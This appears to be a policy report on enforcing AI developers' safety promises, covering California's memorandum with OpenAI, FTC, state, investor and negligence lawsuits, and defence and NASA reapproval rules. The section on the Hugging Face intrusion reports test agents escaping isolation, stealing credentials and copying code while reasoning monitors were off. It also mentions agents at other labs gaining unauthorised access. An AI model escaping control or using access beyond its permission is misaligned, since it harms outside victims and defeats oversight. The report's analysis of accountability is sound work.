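Not For Private Gain asked for much more information, including when the committee had delayed models, what staff it had and how the company told the committee about safety incidents. OpenAI could answer all of these questions without revealing how its models work. The group's September review of the other promises shows how little outsiders can check.

| Promise | What the review found |
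|---|---|
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee, but he and five other directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
| Independent directors run the committees on audit, pay and nominations | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| The company gives the non-profit staff and resources | The contract is not public |
| Senior people are available to meet the attorney general's office, some of them quarterly | Nothing public about the meetings |
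| The non-profit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | No known event has triggered this duty |

The company's own board decides which directors count as independent.

### What a court could order

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking any of these promises. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. If OpenAI had missed the deadline for the second director, Bonta would have had to decide whether the breach justified a lawsuit.

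Under ordinary contract law, a court can award compensation or order the party in breach to do what it promised. Compensation is of little use here because nobody can say how much California loses when a report is late, so the state would more likely ask for an order. A judge could order OpenAI to appoint a director or publish a report, since it is easy to tell whether the company has obeyed, and defying the order would risk fines for contempt. An order to consider only the mission would be much harder to enforce, because the judge would have to work out why the directors voted as they did.

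Even if a state won a lawsuit, OpenAI might therefore only have to pay its legal fees, endure some embarrassment and do what it had already agreed to do. A company in that position can miss a deadline, wait to see whether the state sues, and comply if it does. The agreement is harder to escape than a voluntary pledge, but it doesn't impose a large penalty for lateness.

The state agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given it complete and accurate information, and it reserved all its other rights. If OpenAI misled the state, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer binds him, which is potentially a larger threat. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes an attempt in May 2026 by more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups to get him to reopen the deal. They argued that the Musk trial had revealed new evidence that OpenAI was abandoning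 its mission for profit.

But by then investors had put in $122 billion on the understanding that the restructuring was settled, and a court would be very reluctant to undo it. California had the most leverage before it signed. It immediately gave OpenAI what the company needed, in exchange for promises that OpenAI would keep or break over many years. If the state had consented in stages, allowing each large share sale only after OpenAI had kept the promises due by then, a late report would have delayed money that OpenAI wanted.

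The state may get some leverage back when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which its finance chief has told staff will happen in 2027 or sooner. If the sale changes who controls the company, or materially weakens the non-profit's special shares, the non-profit must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting and pay the reasonable costs of any experts the state hires to review the change. But the memorandum does not give the state a veto, so Bonta would need grounds in other law to object.

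### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, nine months after the agreement, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

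Hugging Face discovered the attack, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It had missed earlier chances to stop the models. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to halt them. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a repair, OpenAI resumed the tests. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests.

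Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a break-in it did nothing to cause, and the owners of the five datasets lost some of their privacy. OpenAI also had to delay training and add new security. The victims get nothing from the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the state and OpenAI. Anyone else who wants compensation has to bring a separate claim.

Not For Private Gain argues that the intrusion calls into question whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to put the mission first. The question is fair, but a bad outcome does not show that anyone put profit first. The promise applies to directors' decisions, and it was staff who let the tests continue in June. The committee could have demanded stricter controls on testing, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes, but has said that the committee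 will oversee the company's investigation.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened its investigation in September 2026 and sued on 16 November, while the Federal Trade Commission and other states pursued their own inquiries. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the non-profit and the company. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. It also argues that people and organisations who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

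The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under the memorandum. It could have sued under those laws even if OpenAI had never signed anything. It presumably chose them because they offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. Bonta is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

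The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it instead counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could delay a product, which could cost the company more than $400,000 within hours.

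OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

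Pusateri has a point about the other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But the state's case also rests on the warnings OpenAI missed and on what it told the public, and accidents at other labs don't rebut those claims. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

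The memorandum should have helped the state most by keeping it informed. OpenAI promised to make senior people available every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations, so Bonta's office could have held two or three such meetings before the attack. Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. Because the meetings are private, outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked about escaped agents or OpenAI volunteered anything. The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report such incidents.

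The agreement could still matter later in the case. If the lawsuit uncovers an email in which OpenAI's directors put revenue ahead of a safety concern, the state could use it as evidence that they broke their promise to consider only the mission. At another company, an email about protecting a launch date would only show that the directors had weighed speed against risk, which they are normally allowed to do.

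## Lawsuits and investigations over misleading statements and harm

California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that don't mention AI. Federal regulators, other states, investors and injured people can also use general laws. A developer that falls behind on a safety promise can lose money in three ways, even though none of these laws makes it illegal to miss a deadline.

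| Legal route | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | The company misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them |
| Securities law | Investors and the financial regulator | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly |
| Liability for harm | The people or companies harmed | The developer was careless, or its product was defective, and this caused the harm |

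### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

A developer can miss a date without deceiving anyone. If it has good reason in January to expect a safeguard by June, its promise is honest even if the work takes until September. The developer is being deceptive if it had no reasonable basis for the date, or if it tells customers in July that the unfinished safeguard already protects them. Release gates, such as a published rule against releasing untested models, carry more legal risk because they describe how a company operates now. If the developer releases an untested model despite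 that rule, it has misdescribed its own conduct.

Courts tend to treat vague promises as ordinary boasting, which lawyers call puffery, so companies are usually not held liable for them. OpenAI's website, for example, describes safety as "core to our mission", but nobody could say exactly what the company must do to make that true. A prosecutor can check a precise promise, such as OpenAI's promise to give a team 20% of its compute, but OpenAI could reply that nobody subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. Consumers mostly see the vague promises, in advertisements, because few of them open the technical documents that contain the precise ones.

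Google paid a penalty over its privacy promises only the second time the FTC accused it of breaking them. Its privacy policy promised to ask for consent before using people's information for a new purpose. In 2010 Google used Gmail data to launch a social network called Buzz, and the FTC charged that this broke the promise. Google settled in 2011 without a fine, but accepted 20 years of privacy audits and an order not to misrepresent its practices. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of violating that order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, then tracking them. Google paid $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year.

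The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money. Once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it more than $50,000. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its order, about 9% of the previous year's revenue. An AI developer might therefore face legal fees and years of supervision for its first broken promise, but it would face large fines only if it broke the resulting order.

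### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. To bring a deception case, the agency would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

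On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

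The FTC has not said which statements it is examining or whether it is interested in late safety work. It confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An investigation does not mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law. Politics may affect what happens next, since the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic told investors that it expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately.

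### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman personally of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety. Most of the case concerns children, suicides and violence, but Florida also cites two slipped promises as evidence.

OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team, but Florida alleges that the team got only 1% or 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest machines. Florida dates the pledge to 2022, a year too early, and omits the four-year term that lets OpenAI argue it was on schedule. Florida also doesn't include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because few consumers had heard of it.

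The other slip concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of necessary testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to the state, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process was "squeezed". This allegation is more useful to Florida because the statements it calls deceptive include the claim that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". "Adequate" is vague, but the court can compare the week of testing with OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Florida took many of these allegations from press reports and will have to prove them.

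The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. If a court treated 30,000 misled users as 30,000 violations, the maximum would be $300 million, the same amount the developer in the opening example stood to lose by waiting three months. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

In June, days after OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that other states had begun a joint investigation. On 3 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking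 until it could show that it could do so safely. Their concern was reasonable, but OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model has reached its danger thresholds. Without them, it would have to delay its models or release them with less evidence about the risks.

By mid-October at least eight states had sued OpenAI, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They too accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July intrusion.

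States can win large sums in such cases. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media. But the states' claims concerned injuries to a great many young users. A state would find it much harder to put a dollar value on the harm from a system card published three weeks late.

### What investors can sue over

Investors can sue if a company's misleading statements led them to pay too much for its shares. They usually have to prove that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

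Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue a public company over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast or a plan, if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about the risks. Even without those warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false. These protections apply to a promise to finish a security project by January, but not to a claim that the project is already finished. Lying about a schedule can still be a crime. Executives of a South Carolina utility were convicted of misleading investors about two delayed reactors.

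Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public, from the 1995 protection. IPO investors also have a stronger right to sue. If the registration statement was misleading about an important fact, they can recover their losses without proving that the company intended to mislead. Suppose investors buy 10 million shares at $100 each and sell them at $70 after learning that a safeguard described in the registration statement never existed. They can claim $300 million. If the company proves that $20 of the $30 fall came from a general slump in technology shares, it owes $100 million.

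Forecasts in an IPO still have some protection, because judges had already developed a rule that specific warnings can make it unreasonable to rely on a forecast alone. Companies therefore warn investors about almost everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's IPO (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After a disaster, shareholders would struggle to argue that the company had not disclosed the danger.

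A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to investors who accused it of concealing a flaw that had exposed users' data while warning only that such problems might occur. Anthropic's general warnings would therefore give it limited protection if it knew of a particular failure and left it out.

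Anthropic's November disclosure that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research would be harder to challenge in court. The disclosure rested on what the company expected from future models, so investors would have to show that it did not expect this, or that it misled them by leaving out facts. A judge who let such a case proceed could order Anthropic to hand over the forecasts that METR saw but could not publish.

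Anthropic promised investors little about safety. Mowshowitz thought its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) played down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants any wider slowdown to apply to the whole industry. It told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic does warn buyers in the filing that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders would therefore struggle to argue that Anthropic deceived them merely because it gave up some profit for safety.

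A company can face securities claims for being careful. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Had the shares fallen, investors could have asked whether it had already decided on the delay when it sold them the stock. The shares rose, so investors had no loss to claim. A developer that quietly skips a safeguard, releases its model on time and sees its shares rise has also caused its investors no loss, no matter how much risk it has imposed on everyone else.

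No investor appears to have sued a leading AI developer over a broken safety promise, though Anthropic's shares had traded for little more than two weeks by early December. There is a precedent in coal mining. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, and the company's shares fell. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, including its accident rate. The company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay the investors $265 million, while the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

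### When a late safeguard harms someone

People harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their loss. Florida's complaint contains two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Product liability could cover more cases, because a victim may be able to win by proving that the product was defective, without proving that the developer was careless. But the court would first have to accept that ChatGPT is a product rather than a platform or protected speech.

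A published safety framework can help either side in a negligence case. A developer that followed a sensible framework can cite this as evidence that it took care. If the developer broke the framework, the victim can use the document to show that the developer foresaw the danger and knew of a practical safeguard. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex had damaged someone's systems. Even if OpenAI persuaded a court that its framework did not strictly require misalignment safeguards for that model, a jury could still ask why the company had listed those safeguards beside the risk. Courts generally treat a company's own policy as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, partly to avoid penalising companies for aiming higher than the law requires.

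A promise can also create a duty where none existed. In 1955, the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but the court held that once it did, and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

Most of those harmed by an AI model would have trouble using this rule. In most states they would have to show either that they, or someone protecting them, relied on the developer's promise, or that the developer's carelessness left them in more danger than if it had promised nothing. A hospital that cancels its own security work because a developer has promised to monitor for attacks could argue that it relied on the promise, but someone who has never read a safety framework could not. The rule also mainly covers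 physical injury and property damage, so a company in Hugging Face's position might not be able to use it to recover the cost of investigating a break-in.

Victims also have to prove causation. Suppose a developer releases a model three months before its promised safeguard against cyberattacks is ready, and criminals use the model to attack 100 companies. The safeguard would have stopped 40 of the attacks, but nobody can tell which 40. Each victim has to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented its own loss, and the chance is only 40%, so all 100 could lose their cases. If the safeguard would have stopped 60, all 100 could win. Victims may also have to prove that the criminals couldn't have done the same with another company's model, and the developer holds most of the records the victims would need.

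The rules are easier for victims when a model acts on its own. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). As described, the clause would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a criminal's deliberate use of a model to attack someone. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

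### The risk that companies will promise less

The main objection to all of these lawsuits is that they penalise companies for making promises. A developer that publicly promises a detailed safeguard and delivers it late gives prosecutors and victims much more to quote than one that promised nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have already written vaguer documents for their legal commitments. More lawsuits could push them to make their voluntary policies vaguer too, so the public would know less about what the companies do.

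This objection is strong against liability for broken promises, but much weaker against liability for harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $80 million of expected harm to other people.

| What the developer does | Cost if it is liable only for broken promises | Cost if it is liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the safeguard and builds it | $50 million | $50 million |
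| Promises the safeguard but does not build it | $80 million | $80 million |
| Promises nothing and builds nothing | Nothing | $80 million |

A developer that is liable only for broken promises does best by making none. If it must pay for harm whether or not it promised a safeguard, it no longer gains by staying silent, and building the safeguard is its cheapest option.

Negligence law is somewhere between the two. A developer without a framework still has to take reasonable care, and a victim can point to what other developers do. Even if every developer promised less, a developer could still be liable. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

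This reply depends on victims being able to prove their losses. If they could prove only half of the $80 million, the developer would expect to pay $40 million and would save $10 million by leaving the safeguard out.

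## Reapproval after an overrun in defence and space programmes

For weapons and spacecraft, the US Congress uses a method that, unlike most lawsuits over late safeguards, does not need a victim who can prove a loss. The agency in charge records a project's approved cost and schedule, called its *baseline*. If the project overruns the baseline by a set amount, an authority above the people running it must decide again whether it may continue, which is called a *reapproval*. No AI developer faces this requirement, and Anthropic can move a deadline in its Roadmap by editing a web page.

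### How the Nunn-McCurdy rule works

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy got the best-known reapproval rule passed in 1982, after steep overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. According to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, by the Congressional Research Service, McCurdy expected fear of bad publicity to force senior Pentagon officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower thought reporting overruns after the fact was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

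The rule covers the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Before a programme enters full development, the department records its planned cost, schedule and performance as a baseline. It then tracks two measures of cost per weapon, one based on the programme's whole cost and the other on production cost alone. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* sets two levels of inflation-adjusted cost growth that count as a breach.

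| Breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

If the department planned to buy missiles at $100 million each, it has a significant breach when the price reaches $115 million and a critical one at $125 million.

Programme managers report these costs every quarter. Once the Army, Navy or Air Force confirms a breach, it must notify Congress within 45 days, explain the causes and name the officials responsible for controlling costs. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold*, the department can't commit money to the programme's major contracts if Congress doesn't receive the required report. The ban lasts until Congress has been in session for 30 days after receiving it.

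A significant breach has no further consequences. After a critical one, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause of the overrun and estimate what it would cost to finish the programme as planned, to finish a reasonably modified version, or to buy something else. The U.S. Code then presumes termination. The secretary must end the programme unless he certifies to Congress, within 60 days of the date when the breach report is due, that:

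- the programme is essential to national security
- no acceptable alternative costs less
- the Pentagon's own cost-assessment office finds the new estimates reasonable
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control the cost from now on

A programme that survives normally loses its latest *milestone* approval, the decision that let it enter its current phase. The department has to restructure the programme to address the root cause of the overrun and get a new approval before signing new contracts, although the official in charge can allow some contracts sooner to avoid waste. The programme then gets a new baseline.

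The main weakness is that the Secretary of Defense leads the department that wants the weapon. He sends Congress his certification but doesn't need its approval. A campaign fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, objects that he can reinstate a programme however large its overrun or delay.

Unit cost is also a rough measure of performance. The Pentagon once cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of making each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17% and the programme had a significant breach. Congress has since relaxed the rule for programmes whose costs rose mainly because of a change in quantity. Unit cost can also miss real overruns because it is an average across the programme. By 2016 the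 first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each overrun by more than 22%, but the class as a whole had not breached.

### Delay as a trigger

Delay alone never causes a Nunn-McCurdy breach, which occurs only when a programme's unit cost reaches set thresholds. The department has to keep paying staff and factories during a delay, so a very late programme will often breach eventually. But a six-month slip in a major milestone only obliges the department to send Congress an extra report, as the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) explains.

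Congress once treated delay as seriously as cost in a rule for the Pentagon's large information systems, found in the U.S. Code's *Reports*. If any milestone slipped by six months to a year, the responsible official had to tell Congress. If it slipped by a year or more, the official had to reassess the system and certify, among other things, that the new schedule was reasonable. The department could not commit money to major contracts if this certification was late. Officials measured delay from the schedule they had first sent to Congress, even if they had since revised it.

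Congress loosened this rule before abolishing it. Until 2014, a system that took more than five years to reach a decision on full deployment needed a new certification. For the next year officials only had to report the delay, and after that the five-year limit disappeared. The whole rule ended on 30 September 2017, having lasted less than ten years. It is the most relevant precedent for a delay trigger because it covered software, which is closer to AI safety work than missiles are.

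NASA's rule covers projects that cost more than $250 million over their lifetime. Under the U.S. Code's *Baselines and cost controls*, the official responsible for a project must alert the head of the agency as soon as a milestone seems likely to slip by six months, or development costs seem likely to rise by 15%. NASA must then tell Congress and explain the problem. If it wants to continue the project, it must also analyse the alternatives within six months.

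If NASA determines that a project's development costs will rise by more than 30%, it must stop spending on the project 18 months after reporting the overrun, except to close it down, unless Congress has passed a law reauthorising it. Funding the project in an ordinary budget bill counts as reauthorisation, so Congress doesn't need to hold a separate vote, but NASA can't reauthorise the project itself.

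| | Weapons | Defence information systems, until 2017 | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay that requires a report | Six months | More than six months | Six months |
| Delay that requires reapproval | None | One year | None |
| Cost growth that requires reapproval | 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original | 25% over the first estimate | More than 30% over the development baseline |
| Who reapproves | Secretary of Defense | Senior defence official | Congress |
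| If nobody reapproves | The programme ends | No money for major contracts | Spending stops after 18 months |

### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force is developing a nuclear missile called Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, which is more than 50 years old. When the Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, it expected the programme to cost $77.7 billion. The first missiles were originally due to be operational in 2029 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

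On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel missile programme had a critical cost breach, with an estimated overrun of 37% and a delay of two years. The Pentagon's review raised those estimates to 81% and at least three years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. The Pentagon said that even a reasonably modified programme would cost $140.9 billion. Most of the growth came from the launch sites, the control centres and the work of converting them.

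William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified Sentinel on 8 July, 172 days after the notice. "There are reasons for the cost growth, but there are no excuses," he said. He withdrew the 2020 approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. The Air Force later concluded that it would have to build new silos because reusing the old ones would cause more delay.

By early December 2026, Sentinel had gone almost 29 months without a new approval. In February, the Air Force had said it expected one by the end of the year and the first operational missiles in the early 2030s. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the Air Force still had no new cost figures ready in September. On 5 December, Wolfe (2026), *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, reported that an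 official said the approval was near.

Work continued in the meantime. In September the Air Force finished stacking an inert missile and said that flight tests would begin in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). But Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), expected the first flight in March 2028, four years late (The Washington Times, 2026). GAO also described the final cost as uncertain.

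The breach gave Congress a much more realistic estimate of the cost, but it did not penalise the people who had underestimated it. The Air Force apparently has to find the extra money alone, so it will come from taxpayers or from the Air Force's other programmes. Its crews will also have to keep the old missiles working for longer than planned.

### The Webb telescope and rebaselining

Congress decided more than once whether to continue the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA set a baseline in 2009 and replaced it in 2011, after discovering that the telescope would cost far more than planned. A House subcommittee voted that July to cancel the project. Congress continued it in November but capped its development cost at $8 billion. In 2018, after more technical problems and mistakes by the contractor, NASA raised its estimate again, this time above the cap. Congress raised the cap the following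 February, and the telescope launched on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the first planned date.

| Estimate | Lifetime cost | Planned launch | Above the 2009 baseline | Above the 2011 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $4.96 billion | June 2014 | | |
| 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 | 78% | |
| 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 | 95% | 9% |

The 2018 estimate was nearly double the cost approved before NASA rebaselined the project in 2011, but only 9% above the 2011 baseline. NASA's 30% rule counts only development costs, so its percentages differ. Without the separate cap, NASA would not have had to return to Congress for permission after the 2018 increase.

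Rebaselining can be legitimate. Once a telescope cannot launch in 2014, managers need a date they can plan around, and they would learn very little from measuring each month's work against the old one. It becomes a problem when the programme is judged only against the new baseline.

The Pentagon could once avoid a Nunn-McCurdy breach by adopting a new baseline after each price increase. Suppose the price of a missile rises from $100 million to $114 million, then $130 million, $148 million and $168 million. If the baseline is reset each time, no single rise reaches 15%, and Congress never hears of a breach. In 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original baseline, under which the missile has a significant breach at $130 million and a critical one by $168 million.

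This change exposed many overruns. Of the 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first to use the new test, 13 were measured against the original baseline, according to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). Most of those programmes were in breach because Congress had started counting cost growth from the beginning, not because they had suddenly become worse run.

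After a critical breach, the department still measures later overruns from a new baseline, because a critical breach is the only event that lets it revise the original one. If the Pentagon approves Sentinel at $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the programme won't have another critical breach until its cost reaches about $176 billion, which is 127% above the 2020 estimate.

### Whether reapproval reduces overruns

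GAO counted 134 major defence programmes between 1997 and 2009. Forty-seven of them, about a third, breached at least once, for a total of 74 breaches. Eighteen breached more than once, including the F-35 fighter (three times) and a missile-warning satellite system (four times). Of those eighteen, only the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was not recertified.

Cancellations remained rare after Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009. By 2016, the Congressional Research Service had found two cancelled programmes, a presidential helicopter and a military radio, out of roughly 20 critical breaches. GAO thought it unclear whether the breach was the reason for cancelling the helicopter.

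The Pentagon averaged 5.7 breaches a year in the 13 years from 1997, but 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless reported that few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy rule for slower cost growth. Budgets were tight, the Pentagon was starting fewer programmes and had cancelled some troubled ones, and a separate 2009 reform had improved its cost estimates. Any of these could explain much of the fall in breaches.

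The number of breaches also depends on how candid officials are. In 2001 a new administration accepted higher independent estimates for several programmes, which contributed to a jump from no breaches to 11. Managers can also keep the number down, as when one reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Future counts may fall simply because the rule covers fewer programmes. In December 2025 Congress raised the size at which a programme counts as major, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

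A low count can also hide an enormous overrun. The cost of the Pentagon's major programmes grew by nearly $50 billion in a single year, and Sentinel accounted for 73% of that (Bertuca, *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays*, 2025). The average time to deliver a major weapon also passed 12 years in 2026, which GAO attributed to "overly optimistic time frames" (quoted in Army Times, *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule*, 2026). Some programmes had postponed important interim steps without moving their delivery dates, so they may be running later than those dates suggest.

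Officials can cancel few programmes and still be making good decisions. Suppose a weapon is worth $12 billion to the country, and its backers promise it for $10 billion, but it will cost $16 billion. By the time the overrun becomes clear, the department has spent $7 billion and needs $9 billion more. Finishing it would get the country a weapon worth $12 billion for another $9 billion, so the secretary should continue. Taxpayers still end up $4 billion worse off than if the project had never started.

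Reapproval does little to discourage optimistic promises, because a low estimate gets the project started and the money already spent then becomes a reason to keep going. Nearly 40% of the breaches GAO studied came after the decision to start production, when there were fewer ways to restructure. Gary Payton, an Air Force official responsible for space programmes, said in 2006 that the real cost typically emerged five to ten years after a low bid. By then the people who made the estimate have probably moved to other jobs, and the contractor may lose little unless it agreed to a fixed price.

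A more demanding first approval might do more good. The research organisation RAND compared Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth to those with the least. It found that the worst performers had typically entered full development too early, with poor plans for managing and buying the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 summary. NASA's rule addresses this problem by barring the head of the agency from signing a development contract for a major project until NASA has demonstrated the necessary technologies in a laboratory or test environment. GAO similarly argues in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that requiring mature technologies could speed up the delivery of weapons.

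### Testing the triggers on an AI deadline

The delay to Phase 1 of Anthropic's extreme-security study shows how these triggers would work for AI safety. Anthropic had started the project by 2 April 2026, 43 days before the original deadline of 15 May. Moving the deadline to 30 September added 138 days, more than three times the length of the original plan.

| Trigger | Delay needed on this plan | Would 138 days be enough? |
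|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy | Counts only cost | No |
| NASA's six-month reporting rule | 184 days | No |
| One-year rule for information systems | 365 days | No |
| 25% of planned time | 11 days | Yes |
| 50% of planned time | 22 days | Yes |

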